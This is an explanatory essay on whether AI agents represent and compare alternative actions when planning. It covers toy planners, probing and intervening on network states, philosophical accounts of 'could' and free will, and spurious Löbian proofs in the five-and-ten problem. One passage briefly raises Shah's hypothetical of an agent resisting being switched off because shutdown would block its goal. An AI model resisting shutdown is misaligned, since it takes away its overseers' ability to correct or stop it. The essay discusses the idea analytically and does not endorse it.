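# Whether AI agents represent alternative options when they plan

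## How the same action can come from different mechanisms

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its situation and outputs actions. A chess program, for example, takes in a position and outputs a move. Someone watching the game cannot see whether the program worked through several moves before settling on one or only ever represented the move it played. People who study planning in AI systems want to tell these cases apart, partly to predict what an agent will do next and partly to decide whether "choice" is the right word for what it does.

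A junction with two routes is enough to show the difficulty. Route A leads to an orchard, where the agent gets a reward of 5. Route B leads to a well, where it gets 3. The agent has to output one letter, and at least three quite different programs could do the job:

- The table program holds a single line, "at the junction, output A". Nothing in it refers to route B.
- The score program holds two numbers left over from earlier trips, 5 for A and 3 for B, and outputs the letter with the larger number. It has no record of where either route goes.
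- The look-ahead program holds a map and a list of rewards. It follows A to the orchard and finds 5, follows B to the well and finds 3, compares the two and outputs A.

Let $s$ be the junction. The table program returns $T(s)$, and the score program returns $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, the action with the highest stored score $Q$. The look-ahead program returns $\arg\max_a R(f(s,a))$, where $f(s,a)$ is the place that action $a$ leads to and $R$ is the reward there.

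All three programs always output A. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions, such as 90% A and 10% B. At this junction the three programs have the same policy, even though one is a single line and another does a small search. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) starts from a similar example, in which a left turn at a junction may follow from weighing two paths, from a cached response to a familiar stimulus, or from a local rule. One such rule is to keep the right hand on the wall, which will get a robot out of many mazes without a map.

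Asking what goal the behaviour serves does not reveal the mechanism either. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that one can write down an objective for any system, even a brick or a bottle cap, by scoring 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Any program that outputs A therefore maximises the objective "output A", however it produces that output.

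### Changing what lies on route B

Now suppose someone puts a reward of 8 at the well and updates the look-ahead program's list of rewards to match. No program has been down route B since the change. The look-ahead program follows both routes on its map as before, finds rewards of 5 and 8, and outputs B. The score program still outputs A because its only entry for B is a number that it revises only after a trip down B. The table program also still outputs A.

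| Program | B holds 3 | B holds 4 | B holds 8, no new trips | B holds 8, after enough trips down B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | A | A | A | A |
| Score | A | A | A | B |
| Look-ahead | A | A | B | B |

So the change in reward separates the look-ahead program from the other two, and experience of the new reward then separates the score program from the table. In the column for a reward of 4, the look-ahead program has made a fresh comparison using the new number, but it outputs the same letter as before. A behavioural test can detect a comparison only when the change is large enough to alter which option wins.

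Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the same contrast with two agents that play noughts and crosses identically. One uses minimax, which works out the best move by assuming that the opponent will also play its best replies. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax agent still plays perfectly, while the table agent loses to almost anybody. Tests of learning agents use subtler changes. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) describes a pair of tasks that differ only in the rewards in one local area, and measures how quickly an agent's behaviour elsewhere adapts to the change. Psychologists use a similar criterion for people, and *Motivational control of habits* describes insensitivity to a changed reward as a hallmark of habit.

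A lookup table can still pass this test if a signpost at the junction shows both rewards and the table has a line for every possible signpost, such as "if A shows 5 and B shows 8, output B". With whole-number rewards from 0 to 9, two routes need only 100 lines, but ten routes need ten billion. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues more generally that a lookup table is practical only in fairly simple environments, and that given an unfamiliar input or a new kind of goal, it can do no better than naive interpolation between the cases it holds. The size of the table needed makes this possibility less of a concern for complex tasks, but the test can't rule it out for a toy junction.

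The loophole also shows that researchers disagree about what they are trying to find out. Shah proposes a behavioural definition, in which an agent is goal-directed if one can predict what it does in new circumstances by asking which behaviour best achieves some goal. A table with every line filled in would meet that definition. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer structurally, as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The full table does no such search, so it is not an optimizer, whatever it outputs. Whether an agent represented an option it did not take is also a structural question, so no amount of matching behaviour will settle it by definition.

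In practice, the hard cases are systems that behave like planners but weren't explicitly built to plan. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes a neural network with no built-in model of its environment or search procedure. It generalised to new situations, learned from fairly small amounts of data, and solved considerably more levels of Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) when it had extra computing time before its first move. These are all things one would expect of a planner, so they are decent evidence that the network does something like planning. They don't establish what it represents as it does so, and in particular whether it represents the moves it rejects.

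### Two questions about the route not taken

Another program, the idle-map program, follows both routes on its map and writes down 5 and 3, then outputs A from a one-line table without using either number. It represents route B and its consequences, but that representation has no effect on what it does.

The question about alternatives therefore has two parts: whether the agent represents them, and whether those representations affect what it chooses. The table program doesn't represent alternatives, while the idle-map program represents them without using them to choose. Sion divides the first part further, separating information about a possible future from the operations that construct or update it. A stored map can make route B available even if nothing traces that route when the agent decides.

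Rats sometimes pause at a choice point in a maze and turn towards one arm and then the other, which looks like deliberation. In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region whose activity tracks where the animal is, as rats came to such a point. As Sion recounts it, the location decoded from the recording ran ahead of the rat, sometimes down one route and then down another. That is good evidence that the rats represented alternative routes, but the recording alone does not establish that these representations helped determine which way the rat went.

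### Looking inside a network

Anyone can sort the toy programs by reading their source code, but a neural network has no such code to read. It is a long calculation on lists of numbers, with coefficients set by training, and it runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list and produces a new one. The network's hidden state is the list at a given layer and a given position in the input.

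A two-layer network for the junction might take in the rewards for routes A and B (5, 3), subtract the second from the first, and output A if the result is positive. Its hidden state after the first layer is a single number, 2. Route B's reward affects that number and so the choice, but a researcher couldn't recover it from the 2 alone, because rewards of 9 and 7 would also give 2. Whether a researcher finds route B's reward therefore depends on which part of the network they examine.

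Language models are neural networks that read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the letter "A" can be one token. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those scores. Sion presented the junction as text prompts to Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. Each prompt described a small graph with two opening actions, A and B, along with rules for moving and rewards at the ends, and asked for one letter. The model's choice was whichever of the tokens "A" and "B" had the higher score, though the highest-scoring token overall was sometimes "To", presumably the start of a sentence. Because the model scores every token, it computes a number for B even when it answers A. That number alone shows only that the model has what the score program has, and leaves open whether it worked out where B leads.

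Sion recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. This gave 62 lists of 5,376 numbers for each prompt, taken from successive stages of the calculation. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers train a probe, a small model that learns to predict one chosen property from the hidden state. They label hidden states from many prompts with that property, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. In exploratory tests, Sion's linear probes, which do little more than take a weighted sum of the numbers, predicted the coming choice between A and B with an accuracy of about 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the layer.

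That result is not very surprising, because the model is about to output the letter and something in its state has to determine which one. It also concerns only the chosen action. Decoding the unchosen route is harder and requires controls for clues that give the answer away. Even then, a successful probe is evidence about the first part of the question but not the second. A probe run on the idle-map program would find route B's reward with perfect accuracy. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) is explicit about this limit. Its probes test whether the state just before an agent's action already contains information about an upcoming need for memory, and it presents its claims as predictive rather than causal.

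To test the causal part, researchers use an intervention, which means they change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as predicted. Overwriting the score program's 3 with an 8 makes it output B. The idle-map program still outputs A when its 3 is overwritten, so that number doesn't affect its choice. The table program contains nothing about route B to overwrite. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an intervention on a network that plays Sokoban, in levels with a shorter and a longer route. The researchers edited the network's internal state, including at squares along the longer route, to steer it onto that route, and measured how often this worked at different strengths of edit.

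### Determinism and chance

The look-ahead program is deterministic, so the same map and rewards always produce the same letter. It still compares 5 with 3, and it outputs A because of the result of that comparison, even though the result was fixed in advance. What it takes for such a program to *have* options is a separate question with its own literature. Large networks can be just as repeatable. When Sion reran 20 inputs as a check, the recorded numbers were identical to the last bit.

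Varied choices are no better as evidence that an agent compares its options. A program that flips a coin at the junction will eventually take both routes, though it contains no information about the orchard or the well. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a 2020 post that connects Shah's two agents with the psychology of habit, repeats a similar example from Shah, in which an agent with a randomly generated policy for every possible history is not goal-directed. Language models often pick the next token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can yield A on one run and B on the next, even if the model has no information about either route.

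An experiment with language models supports the same point. In each trial of *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), a model had to give one of six permitted actions: choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the output as invalid. Before the model responded, the experimenters fixed which action should follow from the condition they had set up and kept that target out of the prompt. The tie between the model's internal state and its action predicted whether it hit the target, but the entropy of its actions, a measure of how widely they varied, did not.

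### Why the mechanism matters

The difference matters most directly when we explain what a program did. "It output A because 5 is more than 3" is true of the look-ahead program but false of the table program, which output A because its table contains A. Whoever filled in the table may well have compared the routes beforehand, but the program didn't. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes, even though the cap itself does no searching.

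The mechanism also affects what we should predict an agent will do, mostly in situations that nobody has tested. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach the door" and "reach something red" explain its past behavior equally well, but they would lead to different actions in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Shah raises a case with higher stakes, the worry that an agent will resist being switched off because it could not then reach its goal. This prediction assumes that the agent works out what would happen if it were switched off, so there is much less reason to expect such resistance from an agent running on stored responses.

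A further question is whether the agent's action counts as a choice. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternative possibilities and control the resulting action. List considers indeterministic algorithms and unpredictability the wrong things to look for. The table program seems clearly to fail this test, because its one line explains everything it does at the junction. An explanation of the look-ahead program has to mention route B. The score program is harder to classify, because it compares something about A with something about B but holds no information about what would happen if it took either.

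## What it means for a deterministic program to have options

With rewards of 5 and 3 at the junction, the look-ahead program will always output A, and anyone who can read its code can predict this. It therefore sounds odd to say that B was an option. Several writers think the oddness disappears once one says what the options consist of, but they give different accounts of this and so classify some programs differently.

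### McCarthy's two stages

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, places the options in the program's own theory of what its actions lead to. McCarthy, who helped found AI research, divides the mechanism behind an action into two stages. One stage works out the available actions and their consequences, and the other picks the action whose consequences the agent prefers. If $\text{Result}(a,s)$ is the situation that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the choice between two actions is

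$$\text{Choose}(a_1,a_2,s)=\begin{cases}a_1 & \text{if the agent prefers } \text{Result}(a_1,s) \text{ to } \text{Result}(a_2,s)\\ a_2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

His example is "greedy John", who prefers more money to less and can end up with either 2 million dollars or 1 million. It follows that John takes the action that brings him 2 million.

$\text{Result}$ gives what would follow from each action but not which action happens, so McCarthy calls it a non-deterministic theory. The rule for choosing then uses this theory to determine, deterministically, what the agent does. The theory can therefore describe several possible futures even if the world follows only one. The entry "B leads to the well" on the look-ahead program's map is correct whether or not anything ever takes route B. McCarthy adds that these results are approximations in whatever simplified space the agent reasons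 in, so a map with two place names is enough.

A chess program works this way on a larger scale. In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) describes how such a program usually lists the moves available in a position, tries and scores each one, and plays the one with the highest score. Because it considers alternatives, McCarthy ascribes a little free will to it and none to a car. He ascribes less to it than to a human player, who compares consequences in detail and can reason about the set of moves as a whole. Players call a position cramped when it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponents. A program that scores moves one at a time may never represent how many good moves there are.

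By McCarthy's criterion, whether a program has options depends on its structure, so one program can have options while another that plays identically has none. Ken Thompson's chess programs for endgames with five or fewer pieces look up their moves in a table. A program that searches until five pieces remain and then switches to such a table has options only while it searches, even if it plays better afterward.

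McCarthy did think that experiments could bear on the matter. In one he proposed, an ape moves a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or right, and a baffle deflects the prize either to the ape or to a rival. With one baffle, the ape could learn which way to push for each setting. With six baffles there are 64 arrangements, and McCarthy would train the ape on 32 and test it on the rest. If the ape succeeded without further trial and error, he thought it reasonable to conclude that it was predicting the bounces. This inference is sound only if the layout has no shortcuts, because if the last baffle alone decided who got the prize, an ape could pass by watching only that one.

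McCarthy suggested examining brain activity in frogs. Suppose an area of a frog's brain responds differently to different flies in its mouth. If the frog saw two flies, showed one taste response and then the other, and consistently chose by taste, he would accept that it compares consequences. This would be somewhat better evidence than the recordings from rats at a choice point, because it links the represented outcomes to the choice, though only by correlation.

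The score program falls just outside McCarthy's definition because it prefers A to B but has no representation of where either leads. McCarthy considers a generalisation in which preferences attach directly to actions, but doubts it because he can't see how to represent commonsense preferences between actions except through the resulting situations. A machine can attach preferences directly to actions by storing a score for each one. Whether a program that does only this has options is partly a matter of definition, but it clearly lacks the look-ahead program's representation of where actions lead.

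### What a program can do and what it represents

McCarthy's 2000 paper also defines what an agent *can* do, without reference to the agent's internal workings. The definition treats the world as a set of connected machines. A machine can bring about a result if, with its output wires cut and signals fed in by hand, some sequence of signals would bring about that result. In his worked example, a machine starts by sending a 2, which moves its neighbour from state 0 to state 2, and the neighbour's state can never go down again. The machine can put its neighbour in state 1, because a signal of 1 would have done so, but it won't send that signal in time.

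If we cut the wire at the junction and feed in B, the agent arrives at the well, whichever of the three programs it runs. In this sense, even an agent running the table program can take route B. The definition identifies an agent's options, which are the actions available to it, but does not settle whether the agent represents any of them.

The answer also depends on where one cuts between the agent and the rest of the system. McCarthy points out that if the cut is at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint motions would do it. A cut at the nerve signals to the muscles accounts for the limits of muscle, but still implies that everyone can ride a unicycle. For a language model, a cut at the output implies that the model can produce any token in its vocabulary, which is far more than most people would call its options.

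### "Could" as a planner's label

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains the word "could" in terms of what a planning program must track. A planner using forward chaining, a simple method, begins with the starting state and collects the states it knows how to reach. If it starts in San Jose and knows how to get from there to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. Once it has added the goal, it has a plan. On this account, "I could get to Berkeley" means that I have found a chain of actions that would take me there if I wanted to go.

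The planner has to start by labeling its basic actions as reachable. If it treated throwing a rock as impossible until it had decided to throw one, it could never find out that throwing a rock would break the window. So it labels every basic action as reachable, including those it will never take. Someone who would never jump off a cliff can truthfully say "I could jump, if I wanted to", even if physics guarantees that he won't want to. According to Yudkowsky, this kind of possibility is part of the agent's map of the world, and no further fact about the cliff makes the sentence true.

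A planner can also rule states out, sometimes many at once. In Yudkowsky's example, the task is to cover one of several boards with dominoes. If you colour the squares so that each domino must cover one grey and one yellow, you can discard every board with unequal numbers of the two colours without trying any layouts. McCarthy notes that people often drop actions with obviously bad consequences before comparing the rest. Someone looking inside a program may therefore find no representation of a particular action, even though the program rejected it as one of a class.

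Yudkowsky distinguishes this "could" from the one that expresses probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that there is some chance of one, which is different from "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to." A language model that gives the token "B" a probability of 10% could output B in the probability sense, but that isn't enough to show that it could in Yudkowsky's sense.

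He also claims that you can't write a decision algorithm that just outputs the only action it can output. He says the algorithm has to suppose that it takes various actions and extrapolate what would follow from each before returning one. This seems false as a claim about every program that selects an action, because the table program outputs A and does nothing else. It is much more plausible for a program facing a problem that nobody has solved for it in advance.

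### Where the work of comparing gets done

Together, these pieces give the agent a set of actions it *could* take, an estimate of what *would* follow from each, and a rule that it *should* take the action with the best estimate. Many game-playing and scheduling programs fit this description, but it is easy to build a useless program that fits it too. If a program at the junction is given the alternatives "A", "B" and "fly", with made-up payoffs of 5, 3 and 900, it will select "fly" and stay where it is, because it cannot fly.

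The design is useful because the estimates match what actually follows from the actions. The program never takes the rejected actions, so no outcome can confirm the estimates for them. If the program is deterministic, its own code may rule out a rejected action. The conditional "if the program took this action, this would follow" is then a counterpossible, which raises further problems. Chess mostly hides this difficulty because the rules fix the position that follows from each legal move, regardless of what the program was going to play.

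A good chess program that doesn't consider alternatives might compute its move straight from the board, with rules such as "if the bishop is here and there are more than three pawns there, move the knight". For such rules to produce good chess, some earlier process must have found many regularities in the game, presumably by trying moves and keeping what worked. The rules would then be a compressed record of those trials. So the comparison of moves may have happened before the program ran, as it did for the bottle cap that Hubinger and colleagues describe. In that case, a researcher who examines only the current run won't find it.

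The opposite mistake is to credit a system with alternatives that exist only in an observer's model of it. A physicist can calculate where a pebble would roll under various pushes, and could even score each path, but those paths exist only in the physicist's calculation. A chess program, however, holds in its own memory positions that would follow from moves it doesn't play.

### List's explanatory test

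Christian List would settle the matter by asking what best explains the system. He counts a system as having free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must at least sometimes have alternative possibilities. And it must have causal control, so that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. For example, a voter's intention to vote "yes" makes the difference to whether she raises her arm if she wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and would also have raised it with the intention in similar circumstances.

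The condition about alternative possibilities seems the hard one for a deterministic program to meet. List answers that whether a program has alternatives depends on the level of description. The exact state of every logic gate in a computer allows only one next step. A coarser description in terms of beliefs and goals fits many such states, which may lead to different actions, so at that level several actions can be possible. At the junction, this works only if the description is coarse enough. "It knows where both routes lead" is compatible with either letter, but adding the rewards of 5 and 3 and the rule of taking the larger leaves only A.

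List has another argument that avoids this problem. When we explain an action by an agent's goals, we assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them and chose one on that basis. Someone who asks why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction wants to know why it carried on *rather than* stopping. List argues that if this is the best way to explain a system, we have good reason to take the options seriously, even if the agent was never likely to choose one of them. He reads Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other" as a choice in which Luther strongly rejected an alternative because taking it would have meant abandoning his values.

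List and McCarthy disagree about the chess computer. List describes it as considering every legal move and playing the one that an objective function rates best, which is very close to McCarthy's description. But List declines to credit it with free will, because a deterministic rule that takes each board position to the next explains it just as well. He thinks we should describe a system as a choosing agent only if doing so explains it better than the alternatives. In a footnote, he concedes the possible objection that if the rule has to mention the objective function, it may not really eliminate the choice. In the abstract of the 2024 version of his paper, List asks whether viewing the system as a choosing agent is "explanatorily indispensable", while in the 2025 abstract he asks for "good explanatory reasons", which sounds easier to satisfy.

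The look-ahead program at the junction is simpler than a chess computer, so by List's reasoning it doesn't count as having options either. We can replace all talk of its options with the instruction "output the letter of the route with the larger reward". The program does count as having options under an internal test, because its memory holds both routes and where they lead.

The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose someone filled in the ten billion lines of the signpost table for ten routes by running a look-ahead program on every possible signpost. Each run of the table reads one line and outputs one route, so it represents no alternatives. Saying that the table looked up the signpost does little to explain why it took route 7, and nobody can survey ten billion lines. But we can predict every action by assuming that it takes the route with the biggest reward. List's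 test therefore gives some reason to call the table a choosing agent, although it fails McCarthy's.

List can soften this result because he allows a realist reading of his test, on which a good explanation in terms of agency is evidence of a real capacity but doesn't constitute it. Finding the table would then defeat that evidence. On this reading, the explanatory test is a reasonable first step when we can't see inside a system, and the internal test replaces it when we can. The narrower question of whether a program represents the actions it didn't take is about its internal structure, so it calls for the internal test. List already grants that the chess computer considers all its moves, so his refusal to attribute free will to it doesn't settle whether it has options.

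The same caution applies to current systems. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela drew on the ideas of Dennett and List to examine two agents powered by language models, and concluded that generative AI meets all three conditions for free will. Describing such agents this way may well be a good way to explain what they do, but it doesn't show whether their hidden states contain anything about the actions they passed over.

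### An objection to List, and a reply

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to choose and adapt without a human intervening in real time. It reserves "strong free will" for systems that can also revise their ultimate goals in light of values, and argues that this requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. Moral responsibility is a third level that also requires sensitivity to norms. The paper warns that developers could use List's view to say "the system decided, not us" when something goes wrong.

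List's paper already contains much of a reply. On his view, moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thinking as well as free will, so a developer can't use his argument to blame an AI system just because it chose. He also separates free will from consciousness. The critique draws on the philosopher Robert Kane to argue that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, and that goals written by a developer don't qualify. List would answer that humans don't control everything that shaped their characters either, and courts still hold them responsible. The critique also says that List treats descriptions in terms of goals as convenient summaries with no causal force, which is hard to reconcile with his condition of causal control.

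The rest of the objection is mostly about the term "free will". The critique cites experiments in which people's willingness to ascribe free will to a system depends on whether they think it is conscious, and List does use the term differently. But *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* places current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy, which it defines to include choosing. Both sides can therefore accept that a program without feelings has options.

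### What counts as an option

So far an option has been a letter, a move or a route, as if these were interchangeable. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, shows that they aren't. In decision theory, an agent picks the option $X$ with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(X)=\sum_O U(O)\,Cr(O\mid X),$$

where $U(O)$ is the value of outcome $O$ and $Cr(O\mid X)$ is the agent's probability for that outcome given $X$. The result depends on how we describe $X$. Imagine finding a bush whose berries are either blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. If the option is "eat a blueberry", the probability of poisoning given that option is about zero, and the danger disappears from the calculation. "Eat a berry from this bush" keeps the danger in.

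Robots have the same problem. Schwarz describes one that gives a probability of 0.2 to something stopping it from moving left, such as a slippery floor or a glass wall. Suppose moving left is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and some other action is certain to yield 9. If the option is to move left, its expected utility is 10 and the robot chooses it. If the option is to send the motor command for moving left, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the robot should choose the other action.

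This suggests that options are acts of trying or deciding, which an agent can perform even when its body fails. Schwarz thinks this is nearly right but too coarse. A marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind chooses among thousands of slightly different postures, and "decide to shoot at the target" describes all of them. "Decide to set my joints at exactly these angles" would distinguish them, but he doesn't think in those terms and wouldn't know which description was true of him. Richard Jeffrey proposed instead that an option is a set of probabilities, such as an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying put. But these probabilities change when the robot learns that the floor is wet, and we still need an explanation of how it gets the new ones.

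Schwarz proposes giving the agent a primitive label for each state that can control its behaviour. The label $L^*$ stands for the command that usually moves the robot left, but it doesn't describe that movement or anything else. The robot learns from experience how likely it is to move left given $L^*$, and it can revise that probability when the floor is wet. AI systems often work roughly like this, with a list of commands and a separate model of what each one does.

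At the junction, then, the option is the letter B, and "arrive at the well" is a consequence the program attaches to it. Finding information about the well in a network's hidden state is not enough to show that the network represents option B, because it might represent the well only as part of the surroundings. The evidence also has to show that the network connects the well to the action that leads there.

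An agent can also represent an option it doesn't have, which is the reverse of the table program's case. Schwarz imagines a demon that strikes you down whenever it detects that you are about to decide to turn left. You might still deliberate about turning left, but you couldn't complete the decision. He sets such cases aside as outside the scope of decision theory.

### Four conditions that can come apart

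These accounts suggest four conditions to check separately:

1. **Options listed.** The program holds a distinct representation of each of at least two actions.
2. **Consequences attached.** For each of those actions, it represents what would follow.
3. **Comparison.** Some step in the computation takes in information about more than one of the actions and ranks them.
4. **Dependence.** The action depends on the result of that comparison, so a different result would have produced a different action.

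| Program | Options listed | Consequences attached | Comparison | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | No | No | No | No |
| Score | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Look-ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The score program gets a "no" for consequences because its 5 and 3 are cached values, stored scores that it reads without look-ahead. It does compare them, and its output depends on the comparison, so it is not a mere reflex like the table program. The idle-map program, which traces both routes and then ignores them, meets the conditions on listing and consequences but fails the other two. If it also compared its 5 with its 3 and ignored the result, it would fail only on dependence.

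Whether the program meets the conditions can also change from moment to moment. When the look-ahead program has traced route A but not route B, B is on its list, but the program doesn't yet represent where B leads. Once it has traced B to the well, both routes are open options, because it represents where each leads and has neither chosen nor ruled out either. It then compares 5 with 3 and chooses a route, so the options are no longer open. In a program this small, B is open for perhaps a single step, and someone who inspected the memory just before or after that step could easily miss it.

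## Agents that can predict or prove their own choice

The look-ahead program's map shows the orchard and the well but not the program itself, so the program can evaluate route B just by reading off where B leads. If the map also includes the program's own source code, as it might for an agent that has to reason about copies of itself, the program may be able to prove that it returns A. The statement "If this program returned B, it would get 3" then starts from something logically impossible, which makes it a counterpossible.

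In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Logicians call such a conditional vacuously true. If the program returns A, then "if it returns B, it gets 3" is true, but so is "if it returns B, it gets 900", so the truth of these conditionals doesn't show what the program would get by returning B. A program that ranks its actions by the conditionals it can prove might therefore rely on one that is only vacuously true.

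### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can happen in a very easy decision. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is money. Let $A$ be the number it outputs and $U$ the money it gets. The world pays whatever the agent takes. The agent has the source code of both programs, and it spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

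$$(A=5 \rightarrow U=x)\ \wedge\ (A=10 \rightarrow U=y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x>y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

One would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10. But let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0", and consider the following argument:

1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
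3. The world then pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half is vacuously true. $P$ is therefore true.
4. The agent's own proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3, because it has the code of both programs. So it can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove $P$.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Steps 1 to 3 look circular. On their own, they show only that *if* the agent had a proof of $P$, acting on it would make $P$ true. Löb's theorem supplies the missing proof. It says that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$. With $\Box X$ standing for "$X$ is provable", this is

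$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P.$$

The theorem implies that the system can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true" only for sentences $P$ that it can already prove. This is surprising because the statement seems to express only harmless trust in the system, so one would expect the system to be able to prove it for any sentence.

The statement "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true, but only because the agent takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and point out that more thinking or learning won't fix the error. The agent never takes the 10, so it never sees what the 10 would have paid.

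Löb's theorem as stated puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for systems with limited memory and processing speed, so a time limit alone doesn't reliably avoid the problem.

### How much depends on the search

Step 2 is the most questionable. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a proof of $P$ may exist without the agent acting on it, because the agent might first find a proof that favours the 10. Demski and Garrabrant's agent avoids this problem only because its rule is asymmetric, which they admit is a slight cheat. It takes the 10 by default and the 5 if it finds a proof that favours the 5. An agent that tries short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds will take the 10 here, because it is very easy to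 prove that each bill pays its face value.

The sensible proof isn't always the shorter one, though. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that may take action 1 for a payoff of 5 or action 2 for a payoff of 10. If the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the 10, the sensible proof has to work through that calculation, while the spurious proof in favour of action 1 can ignore it and stay about as short as before. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of the spurious proof. An observer couldn't tell from the agent's behaviour that the comparison behind its choice was worthless.

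Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out how the order matters for one simple class of agents. These agents have an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence is provable. For each action, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove. If the agent can prove that it won't take some action, then every payoff for that action is provable, and it stores whichever comes first on the list. Suppose the list for taking the 5 starts with 5 and the list for taking the 10 starts with 0. It follows from Benson-Tilsen's theorem that the agent takes the 5. If both lists start with 10, it takes the 10. Starting every list with the highest possible payoff is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the true payoffs are.

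### Two attempts to define the conditional

The agent would not need a lucky search order if "if this program returned B" had a better definition. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) examines two candidate definitions. It starts from causal decision theory, which evaluates an action on a graph of causes and effects by cutting the links from the action's causes, setting the action by hand, and calculating what follows. This method handles the two bills easily, because setting the action to taking the 10 gives a payoff of 10 even if the agent is certain to take the 5.

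Soares and Fallenstein argue that it does less well when something else in the world runs the same program as the agent. For example, two identical deterministic agents might play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the opponent cooperates with probability $p$, and the agent treats $p$ as fixed, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $2p+1$, so the agent defects. But the two outputs have to match, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each. Many decision theorists still think that defecting is rational here, but Soares and Fallenstein think it is a mistake.

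Their graphical approach adds a node for the output of the algorithm, with arrows to both players' actions. Setting that node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" gives 1. The graph can also include chance. If the opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

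The graph is difficult to construct. A method for drawing it would have to recognise the agent's algorithm even when someone has rewritten it in another programming language. It is also unclear how far a change to one node should spread. Some programs don't refer to the agent but have outputs that correlate with its output, and other agents may act on a rough model of it. Nobody has a rule for what these programs and agents would do if the agent's algorithm returned a different output from its actual one.

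The other approach, proof search, does away with the graph. It treats the environment as a program $E()$ that contains the agent $A()$. The procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome $o$ and action $a$, it checks whether Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves

$$A()=a \rightarrow E()=o,$$

and it returns the first action for which there is a proof. In the game between identical agents, there is no proof that either action yields 3. There is a proof that cooperating yields 2, so the procedure cooperates. It never has to locate the agent in the environment, since the proofs do that implicitly.

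Soares and Fallenstein accept that the procedure needs an oracle, because they want a definition of the best action rather than a practical algorithm. A worse problem is that the procedure can give wrong answers about other programs. One example is a program that always returns Low, in a setting where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that this program never returns Med, so it also proves that "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it identifies Med as the best action. The table program at the junction has the same problem. It provably outputs A, so under this definition every answer to "what would it have got from B?" is correct.

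When the procedure evaluates itself, spurious proofs never lead it to a worse outcome, for much the same reason as with Benson-Tilsen's agents. If it could prove that it won't return some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. It would then return that action, which would contradict the first proof, or return another action that actually leads to the best outcome. This argument does not explain what the conditional means for any other program.

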